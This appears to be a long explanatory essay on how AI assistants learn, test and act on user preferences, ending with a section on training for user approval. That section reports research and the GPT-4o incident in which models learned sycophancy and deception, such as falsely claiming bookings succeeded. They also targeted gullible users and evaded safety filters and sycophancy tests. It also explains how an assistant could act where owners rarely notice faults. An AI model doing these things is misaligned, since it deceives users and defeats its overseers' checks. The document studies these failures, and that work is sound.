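A simulated test can also be circular if the assistant's assumptions match those used to create the users. Suppose a researcher creates 1,000 owners, 300 of whom dislike same-day moves and have a 0.5 chance of complaining about each one. The assistant makes ten such moves for every owner. About 700 owners never complain, and on average only 0.3 of them dislike the moves. If the assistant knows the original 30% and also assumes a 0.5 chance of complaint, it will correctly calculate that a silent owner has a 0.04% chance of disliking the moves.

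That result was guaranteed because the assistant used the same prior and likelihood that generated the data, in which case Bayes' rule makes its probabilities correct on average. The test can reveal a programming error, but it can't show that 0.5 is a sensible assumption about people.

If the researcher lowers the owners' reporting probability to 0.1 without changing the assistant, about 805 owners stay silent, and 105 of them (13%) dislike the moves. The assistant still reports 0.04% because it was calibrated only to owners who complain half the time.

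When one language model both simulates the user and scores the agent, the same assumptions can affect both roles, and this can be hard to notice. In the main TellOnce experiments, GPT-6 Luna played the user, extracted rules from the user's complaints, checked the agent's work against those rules and scored the final results. If Luna takes "keep it brief" to mean fewer than 100 words, it will apply that reading when it complains, checks and scores, even if a real user would have meant something else.

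As precautions, Zhou and colleagues didn't tell the scorer which system had produced the work, and they had the rival systems also use Luna to manage their memories. But TellOnce had Luna check the work before delivery and ask for repairs, so any interpretation of the preferences that the checker and scorer shared could have helped TellOnce in particular. The results show how much of TellOnce's advantage depends on this step. With GPT-5.6 Luna doing the tasks on the ClawArena benchmark, the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences in 73.6% of rounds with the best rival system and 34.7% with TellOnce. Giving the agent TellOnce's relevant rules as plain text, without the checks, reduced this to 49.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the checks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 of the 19 points gained came from adding the checks and repairs.

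Nathani and colleagues looked for a simpler kind of favouritism, where a model playing the user prefers proposals from its own kind. They concluded there was none because Claude had the highest acceptance rate whichever model played the user. Claude's lead therefore doesn't depend on a user that favours it, but this doesn't rule out favouritism towards other assistants. When Qwen replaced GPT-5-mini as the user, Qwen's acceptance rate as the assistant rose by 15 points, compared with at most 7 for any other assistant. Qwen may prefer its own proposals, or a less demanding user may help the weakest assistant most.

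### Tests that break the circle

The simplest remedy is to make the simulator answer by a different rule from the one the assistant assumes. For example, the simulated owner could click at random 20% of the time. An assistant that knew the owner's weights perfectly but assumed no random clicks would get a yes to 86% of the proposals it gave a 95% chance of approval, and to 14% of those it gave a 5% chance. If both kinds of proposal were equally common, the overall approval rate would still match its prediction of 50%. The researcher therefore has to compare predictions with answers at each level of confidence, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

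The simulator could also choose the top item in a list, or complain only about changes it has noticed. No single rule has to be realistic. If an assistant's estimates stay accurate under several different rules, its success is less likely to depend on having assumed the same rule the simulator uses.

A second test changes the preference partway through, as PAHF's tests did between phases. One of Liu's scenarios has a user who used to like entertainment but has recently asked for more technical reading. An agent told to prioritise completing the task followed the old preference. The user had announced the change, so the agent only needed to give the newer statement more weight. In a harder version, the simulator would change its preference at a random time without saying so, and the test would count the assistant's mistakes before it detects the change. The assistant's designers shouldn't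 know how often such changes happen, or they could build the right rate into the assistant.

The strongest tests use people who played no part in building the simulator or the assistant, as Zhou and colleagues did when they compared the simulator with five researchers. They also tested rules built from real corrections instead of simulated complaints, using two months of one person's work with coding agents. They extracted 142 corrections, set aside 19 as test tasks, and built the rules from the other 123. They wrote the criteria for the test tasks by hand.

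Six models followed the person's preferences 31.6% of the time without any rules and 54.0% with the relevant rules as plain text. Adding explicit criteria and a check on the agent's work to the same rules raised this to 70.1%. This 16-point gain is close to the gain that checking produced on ClawArena, where the preferences were invented. That makes it less likely that the ClawArena result comes only from Luna grading its own work. But the evidence comes from one person, whose preferences about leftover debugging files may be easier to check than an owner's feelings about a 14:00 meeting.

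A designer could also test a simulated user with the written accounts from Oh and colleagues' human study, running it through the same weeks to see whether its trust falls by about 1.9 points after an unauthorised action and then recovers by about 1.3. If its trust recovers fully, the designer would need to correct the simulator before using it to judge an assistant that acts first and apologises later.

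## Are people stable enough to model as a fixed persona?

In March, a user approves moving the budget meeting on their calendar from 9:00 to 14:00. In June, the assistant proposes the same move and the user refuses. If the assistant has stored the persona "likes clear mornings", it has to decide whether the refusal is a reason to change that persona.

### Four reasons for a different answer

The refusal could be *noise*, meaning the owner still wants what they wanted in March but was distracted or found the choice close. The *situation* could have changed, perhaps because the school holidays have started and the owner has to be home by two, or because a recent mistake has made the owner trust the assistant less. The latent preference itself could have changed (*preference drift*), as when an owner comes to like an early start. Or the owner may have had no view in either month and *formed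 a preference when asked*, influenced by what the assistant mentioned. In March it mentioned the free morning, and in June it mentioned the four colleagues who would have to rearrange their day.

Each reason calls for a different response. The assistant should average out noise, record the feature that makes one situation different from another, and give old answers less weight after drift. If the owner forms a view only when asked, the assistant needs to put the question better, because repeating it would measure the wording as much as the owner. A single refusal can't show which response is right, but a longer record might:

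| Reason | What the assistant would see |
|---|---|
| Noise | Answers differ even minutes apart, in no particular direction |
| Different situation | Answers change with the circumstances and change back when the circumstances return |
| Preference drift | Answers close together agree, answers far apart agree less, and the old answer doesn't come back |
| Preference formed when asked | Answers depend on the wording, the order or the other options |

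Suppose that when the assistant asks the same question twice in one day, the two answers agree 82% of the time. This would happen if each answer had a 10% chance of departing from what the owner wants, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Answers three months apart agree only 69% of the time. When a preference has reversed in between, the two answers agree just 18% of the time, so reversals in about 20% of preferences would explain the drop:

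$$0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.69$$

A change of season could produce the same drop, though, and the assistant might have to wait until the following March to find out.

Simulated tests usually include only one of the four reasons. For instance, PAHF's tests changed the simulated users' preferences between phases, on a date the researchers chose. Studies of real people have to deal with all four reasons at once.

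### Repeated choices about kidneys

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from participants who had completed at least half of the 600 questions, 19 in one study and 52 in another.

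On pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the four pairs that divided participants most, they departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered consistently on all six pairs. Two answers from the same person on the same pair conflict more often than these rates suggest. If everyone departed from their usual choice 14% of the time, any two such answers would differ with probability $2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14$, or 24%.

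Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. Their answers varied most when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients nearly equal scores. The Bernoulli approval model predicts the same pattern, since answers vary most near the line between yes and no. Much of the inconsistency could therefore be noise around a stable preference.

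Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the preferences themselves by fitting a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. People seem to have resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. But this comparison understates the difference, because the researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, and models based on more answers are less erratic. Models based on 60 answers also disagree when preferences stay the same, agreeing only 88.6% of the time for an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly.

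The researchers take the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. The gap could also be noise, because the real participants wavered and the imaginary one never did. A better comparison would use an imaginary participant with fixed weights who wavers as often as a real person.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, provides somewhat better evidence of drift. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of a similar task, with eight features per patient. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Agreement between models of the same person's sessions also fell as the time between sessions grew, which drift would cause but steady noise would not. However, the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12), and the sessions covered at most two weeks.

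Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on two measures: the consistency of their answers and the consistency of their session models. The steadier half on both measures contained 147 people, and the less steady half on both contained 153. Because the splits were at the median, the group sizes don't measure how many people are unstable in absolute terms. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group than for the steadier one. In three of four tests on the less steady group, the error rate also rose as the number of questions since training increased.

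Even the steadier group came to base its choices on fewer features over the sessions. Its members may have grown tired, which would make their early answers a better reflection of what they care about, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices don't show which explanation is right for a given person, so researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. If an assistant averages the early and late answers instead, the result may describe a view the person never held.

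Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients. A calendar's owner has had far more practice at deciding when to hold meetings, so their choices may be more stable. On the other hand, 404 of the 1,410 people in the study by Keswani and colleagues passed the attention checks and kept coming back, and they may have been more consistent than the rest.

### Traits and habits

A persona usually describes traits and habits, not how someone decides close calls, and there is good evidence that some traits and habits are fairly stable. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also completed a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and answered questions from the General Social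 Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later.

Participants' personality scores hardly changed between the two occasions. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the scores lined up perfectly. But participants gave the same answer to a survey question only 79.5% of the time. Personality scores are more stable partly because each one combines answers to several questions, so some of the errors cancel out.

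In the revised study, the researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 answer as each participant, using different amounts of information. The table shows how often each method reproduced participants' original answers to 150 survey questions.

| Source of the answer | Match with the original |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
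| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often quote a figure of 85% from the original version of this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is the share of answers the simulation got right divided by the participants' agreement with themselves. On the same scale, the 72.8% in the table becomes 92%, while giving everyone the most common answer, which requires knowing nothing about the individual, would score 75%. The interview and survey answers therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and matching a person's own consistency.

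A model could predict these people's answers with more than 79.5% accuracy. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time would give the same answer twice about 79% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88% of the time, because only the person's answer would contain noise.

The interviews helped predict attitudes and personality, but not choices about money. In the economic games, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

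Research on attitudes to risk shows a similar split between what people report about themselves and what they do in a test. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people and estimated each measure's *reliability*, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 for their reports of how often they did risky things, and 0.25 for their choices between options such as lotteries.

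The averages hide large differences between habits. Reliability was 0.91 for reports of smoking but only 0.18 for reports of ethically risky behaviour. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, researchers usually measure people twice, one or two weeks apart, and may treat a correlation of 0.8 between the scores as evidence that the measure is reliable. By roughly this standard, a persona could sensibly include smoking but not the outcome of one lottery task. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that different measures of risk preference agreed poorly. An assistant that has stored "takes risks" because its user goes climbing therefore has little reason to assume the user would accept a 35-minute airport connection.

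Low reliability doesn't rule out a stable trait, since averaging can remove noise. If one measurement has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ measurements has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

provided that the errors are independent and the trait doesn't change. With a reliability of 0.25, twelve measurements are enough to reach 0.8. With 0.6, three are enough. An assistant can therefore learn something lasting from answers that are individually unreliable, which is the best argument for keeping a persona at all.

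People can change even when reliability is high, because a correlation compares their positions relative to one another. If a recession made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, but every stored persona would be out of date. Two weeks is also short compared with how long someone might use an assistant. In the data that Bagaïni and colleagues pooled, correlations fell substantially as the interval grew, although some differences between people lasted for years.

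A persona can reasonably include broad traits and long-standing habits, but these don't settle most particular decisions. Two equally conscientious owners may disagree about whether to move a budget meeting, and each may find it a close call.

### Preferences that people construct

So far, we have assumed that the owner has a preference and that the answers reflect it, even if imperfectly. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a reason to doubt this. They asked people to choose between two bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a large win. They also asked how much money each bet was worth. Many people chose the bet with the likelier win but put a higher price on the other one.

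If people looked up a stored preference, they should rank the same bet first in both questions. Random mistakes would cause reversals about equally often in each direction, but these mostly went one way. Pricing a bet seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, and choosing between bets seems to draw it to the odds. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others concluded that people often *construct* a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. A calendar's owner might likewise choose 14:00 over 16:00, but say they would give up more of their lunch break to get 16:00.

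*Beyond expert users* turns this idea into a model of how people shop, called COPREF. The user has a *preference state*, a list of the features they have formed a view on, which starts short and grows during the conversation. If someone is buying hiking boots, a question from the agent is enough to add their budget to the list. An example adds style, because they may not know which style they like until they have seen a few boots. A technical explanation adds lug depth, the depth of the tread, because they can't have a view on it until they learn that it affects which ground they can walk on safely.

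The researchers tested these assumptions on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This shows that help lets people answer, but the researchers counted any written preference and didn't ask again later, so some answers may have been no more stable than the difficult kidney choices.

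CoShop, a benchmark based on the model, tests how well agents help such users. It simulates 100 users for each of three kinds of product: clothes, films and books. Each user's target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features in their preference state. They succeed if the user picks the target.

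None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time on any kind of product. The best results were 56% for clothes, by GPT-5.2, 46% for films and 20% for books. Searching was not the main problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to work with a COPREF user. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with simulated users who could answer a question about any feature, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

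By the end of a conversation, users had formed at most 54% of the relevant preferences on average, and none of the models volunteered a technical explanation. But undeveloped preferences don't account for every failure. GPT-5.2 included the right item of clothing among its recommendations 65% of the time, nine percentage points more often than users picked it. Users sometimes missed the right item because a model left out or misdescribed item features. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items during the conversation with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

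COPREF adopts a weaker version of the view it draws on, that people construct their preferences. Each simulated user has a fixed target, and the agent helps them discover its features. Once formed, a preference never changes. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the question affected which bet people ranked higher, so there may have been no settled preference to discover. If preferences are constructed in this stronger sense, showing boots in a different order could leave the user wanting a different pair, and we could not judge which order was better by checking a record of the user's "true" target.

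*ACCORD* (2026) adds users who have to adjust their preferences, in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. Some preferences are unstated requirements, and others are flexible. Some are impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock, so the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead. Others are *triggered*. For example, the user only realises they want running shoes with carbon-fibre plates when the agent mentions a pair that has them.

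The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. In shopping, the models averaged 0.71 to 0.84 (out of 1) on unmentioned requirements but 0.09 to 0.30 on triggered preferences, of which there were only about 35 across the 100 tasks. The paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest in both settings, yet in travel Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on them than on preferences that were impossible to satisfy.

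Telling the models to consider at each step whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences did not consistently improve their results, and some weaker models then asked so many questions that they failed to finish. Asking more questions can't by itself uncover a triggered preference, because the simulated user reveals it only when the agent mentions the particular feature. A calendar assistant that asks "Any preferences for Wednesday?" may likewise get a sincere "no" from an owner who would object as soon as they saw the budget meeting at 14:00.

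*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues on philosophical grounds against treating preferences as the basic thing to learn. It holds that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. An owner may value both an uninterrupted morning of writing and being available to colleagues. If neither is better and they aren't equal, the owner could choose writing on Tuesday and colleagues on Thursday without having changed or made a mistake.

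Philosophers test for such cases by slightly improving one option. If the owner were indifferent, 15 more minutes of free time should tip the choice to writing. If it doesn't, the two options weren't equal. The test is harder to apply to an approval record, because a noisy owner near the line would also keep choosing both ways after the improvement.

The paper proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would agree on, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. For example, a good human secretary wouldn't cancel a colleague's meeting on a director's whim, whatever the director had approved in the past. Such standards are a steadier guide for an assistant than a persona. But the assistant can't tell from them whether this owner would like the meeting at 14:00, so it still has to learn some preferences and notice when they change.

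### Forgetting old answers

An assistant that assumes its owner never changes can take a long time to notice that they have. Suppose the owner has approved 18 of 20 proposals to clear a morning. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 19$ and $\beta = 3$, and the estimated approval rate is 86%. The owner's preference then reverses, and the owner refuses every further proposal. After $n$ refusals, the estimate is

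$$\frac{19}{22+n}$$

The estimated chance of approval reaches exactly one half after 16 refusals and falls below it after 17. At one proposal per working day, the assistant needs more than three weeks of unbroken refusals to conclude that the owner is more likely to say no than yes. A longer history makes the assistant slower to adjust. After 180 approvals in 200 proposals, it would need 161 refusals in a row.

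The assistant can instead *discount* old evidence. Before it adds each new answer, it multiplies its existing counts of approvals and refusals by 0.9. The latest answer then counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. The total approaches $1/(1-0.9)$, or ten effective answers, however long the history. If nine of the ten were approvals, the estimate after $n$ straight refusals is

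$$\frac{9 \times 0.9^n}{10} = 0.9^{\,n+1}$$

This falls from 53% after five refusals to 48% after six, so six are enough, whether the owner has been answering for a month or for years.

Discounting older answers makes the estimate noisier. If the owner's true approval rate stays at 90%, the discounted estimate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for an ordinary average of 200 answers. The owner will also refuse two proposals in a row about twice in every 200 by chance, and each time the estimate will fall from around 90% to 73%. In the earlier calendar example, an assistant that couldn't ask should act only above 80%, so it would stop making moves that the owner still wants.

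The assistant can also model the change directly. Suppose it assumes that an owner who welcomes these moves approves 90% of them, an owner who doesn't approves 10%, and a welcoming owner has a 2% chance of switching before each answer. If the assistant starts out certain that the owner is welcoming, one refusal raises the probability of a switch to 16%, and a second raises it to 65%. This reacts faster than discounting, and a few approvals would quickly reverse a false alarm. But it works well only if the assumed rates are about right. For example, it would miss a gradual decline from 90% to 60%, or treat it as a series of abrupt changes.

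Both methods treat every lasting change in the answers as drift. If the owner refuses afternoon meetings during the school holidays, an assistant that discounts old answers will forget the term-time preference by September and have to learn it again. Recording whether it is term time would let the assistant keep both preferences. The assistant therefore has reason to ask why after an unexpected refusal, before it discards old answers.

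The right discount also depends on how stable the preference is. A habit as stable as smoking needs little, while a view the owner formed during one conversation may need a lot. This discount applies only when a new answer arrives, so the assistant still needs to lower its confidence as time passes. The kidney studies lasted only two weeks, so they can't show how much to lower it.

### Acting on a persona

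One way to get an up-to-date persona is to ask the user to write it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this with learning from choices. In the study, 267 people made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. An agent that saw the 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of a person's new choices, and one that saw the written instructions predicted 71%. Seeing as few as two past choices was as useful as seeing the instructions.

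People found it hard to describe how they choose. The written form wasn't the problem, since instructions written by an AI predicted people's choices about as well as their past choices did. When people had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they also did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. These results come from a single sitting, so they show how hard it is to describe a current preference but don't measure how quickly the description goes out of date.

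The risk is greater when an agent builds the persona itself and gives it more weight than the user's current request. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of 32 synthetic users, half of them wealthy and half in financial trouble. The models recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The flights, between Denver and Chicago, cost from \$91 to \$883.

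When the request didn't mention price, eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with usable results. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference averaged \$198 on flights. This isn't necessarily harmful, since wealthy travellers may well prefer a direct flight or a better seat. But some of the difference remained when users explicitly asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging \$336 to wealthy users and \$128 to poorer ones, a gap of \$208, compared with \$21 for GPT-5 and \$20 for Opus 4.8.

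Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may judge "cheapest" relative to what it believes the user can easily afford. But being able to afford a more expensive flight doesn't show that the user wants one, and the request is strong evidence that they don't. Suppose that 90% of wealthy travellers care more about comfort than price, but only 1% of those would ask for the cheapest flight, compared with 60% of the rest. After such a request, the probability that the traveller mainly wants a low price is

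$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.87$$

I assumed these rates, but the persona would outweigh the request only if the request were very weak evidence. The persona is weak evidence about an individual. In the interview study, Park and colleagues found that a model given someone's demographics predicted their attitudes barely better than guessing the most common answer.

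Users can't easily prevent the problem by hiding part of their profile. Blocking financial information removed most of the gap, but blocking employment, health or neighbourhood generally left it in place and sometimes widened it. Without the profile, agents inferred wealth from emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a larger gap on flights after reading two emails (\$175) than with access to the whole inbox (\$91), probably because it nearly always opened the two financial emails first. Models also rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else, so a user would have had little reason to complain.

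The study used invented people who were clearly rich or clearly poor, and each agent replied only once, so the gaps may differ for real users who can object. Still, a stated maximum price may be a simple safeguard, since the gap nearly disappeared for most of the more capable models when users gave one, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A designer could also have ordinary software sort the flights by price whenever the user asks for the cheapest, so that the persona affects only what the request leaves open, such as the choice between two flights at the same price.

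## What happens when an assistant is rewarded for approval itself?

So far, the assistant has used approval as evidence, revising its estimate of what the owner wants after each yes. A designer can also make approval the reward and train the assistant to do whatever gets the most yeses. An assistant trained this way can behave quite differently with the same owner.

In the earlier example, owners were either clearers, who want free mornings, or keepers, who want meetings left alone. Owners said yes to a plain question 54% of the time, and a yes raised the probability that the owner was a clearer from 40% to 67%. Suppose the assistant instead writes "Everyone else is happy with 14:00, so I'll go ahead. All right?", and 98% of clearers and 90% of keepers agree. Owners then say yes 93% of the time, but a yes raises the probability from 40% to only 42%. An assistant rewarded for approval should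 therefore use the second wording, even though the plain question is better for learning what the owner wants.

Christiano's approval-directed machine would partly avoid this problem, because it would choose actions by the rating a person would give them after proper thought. Companies instead collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which people often give without much thought.

### Raising approval without serving the owner

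An assistant can most easily get undeserved approval by pleasing the owner in the moment, for example by praising a bad plan for the week. It can also change what the owner wants, so that the owner approves of what it was going to do anyway. Or it can act where the owner is unlikely to notice a fault.

The last of these requires no flattery or persuasion. Suppose, as in the earlier calendar example, that a welcome action gains the owner 1 unit and an unwelcome one loses them 4. Suppose also that the owner mentions half of the unwelcome actions they notice, and sometimes complains when the assistant does nothing and the morning stays full.

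| Action | Chance it is unwelcome | Chance the owner notices if so | Complaints per 1,000 times | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the budget meeting | 10% | 90% | 45 | +0.5 |
| Leave the calendar alone | n/a | n/a | 30 | 0 |
| Decline a colleague's invitation in the owner's name | 60% | 5% | 15 | −2 |

Ranking the actions by complaints exactly reverses their ranking by value. Declining invitations is unwelcome 600 times in 1,000 but draws only 15 complaints.

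An assistant that uses complaints as evidence can correct for underreporting if it knows the reporting probabilities, which are 45% for moved meetings and 2.5% for declined invitations. Dividing each complaint rate by its reporting probability gives the true rates of 10% and 60%. But if the assistant is rewarded for getting few complaints, knowing the reporting probabilities makes things worse, because it can tell from them which actions the owner rarely checks.

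### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a language model learns from this kind of reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users would. The researchers then trained Llama to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

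They used four settings, and in each one the simulated users tended to reward something harmful:

| Setting | What the users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking assistance | News that a booking had succeeded, when they couldn't see that it had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
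| Advice on a risky action | The rest of the conversation, if they had taken the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers so that they would take it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

These cover all three ways of raising approval. The therapy and political models pleased the user, the advice model changed what the user decided to do, and the booking model relied on a failure the user couldn't see. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved almost entirely acceptably except in some of the risky-action conversations.

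Users probably wouldn't all reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users doing so. Before each conversation, the model saw a short history of the user that revealed traits such as "gullible" or "independent". It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give the rest appropriate advice. In one comparison, two versions of a chef named Mateo, who differ only in these traits, describe shouting at their staff and families. The model tells the independent Mateo that it takes courage to recognise the harm, but tells the gullible one that his staff are incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

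Rewarding approval can favor flattery even when only 2% of users are gullible. Suppose honest advice gets approval from 40% of the gullible users and 80% of the others, while flattery gets approval from 90% of the gullible users and 20% of the others. Flattering everyone would lower overall approval from 79.2% to 21.4%, but flattering only the gullible users would raise it to 80.2%. The gain is just one percentage point, but nothing in the reward counts against it. A persona helps an honest assistant serve each user better, but it also makes this targeting possible. In follow-up tests where half the users were open to manipulation, the model could sometimes identify them from subtle differences in their first messages.

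### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and in the booking setting the trained model learned harmful behaviour that the filter missed. In one example, a user asks about a pass for a film festival, and the ticket system returns an error. Without filtering, the trained model invents a price and dates. With filtering, it suggests that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring and that the user should perhaps try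 a shorter film first, which a filter or the user would have more trouble recognising as a fault.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. On one test of *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement or flattery, the original model scored 0.14 and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored 0.13. Adding safety data to the therapy training, when all users were open to manipulation, lowered the score to 0.06. A company relying on this test would have concluded that the safety data had worked, but the model was still harmful in therapy conversations.

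This experiment shows what can happen if some users reward harmful replies. It can't show how many real people do, because its simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed them to. Williams and colleagues also note that users differ from the paid workers who rate replies for AI companies. A model usually knows nothing about the particular worker who will rate its reply, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

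### The GPT-4o update

A reward of this kind contributed to problems with ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

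OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, such as those to memory and the use of newer data, had each seemed beneficial but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. So the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, but it fits what Williams and colleagues found.

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly gone well. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users. A trial that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in it.

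OpenAI said in its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delay even when user trials looked good.

OpenAI also changed the reward by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. Results from live traffic are more informative, because a model trained to lower a score should do well on a similar one. Early measurements of that traffic found 69% less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users.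 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that a later update, made with more than 170 mental-health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

### What real users reward

Models from more than one company show this pattern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, even though such replies can impair their judgment.

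Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used an automatic classifier to find conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, possible distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users gave moderate and severe cases of all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

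When there were signs that harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments in ways that weren't their own. This is probably because many of them expressed regret, for instance after sending a partner a message the assistant had written. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, since people who still believe something false don't recognise the harm and have no reason to complain.

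These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as replies picked at random, so the model neither reproduced the bias in the raw thumbs data nor corrected the behaviour.

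The most recent measurement of sycophancy comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Among a million conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's advice and 9% when they didn't.

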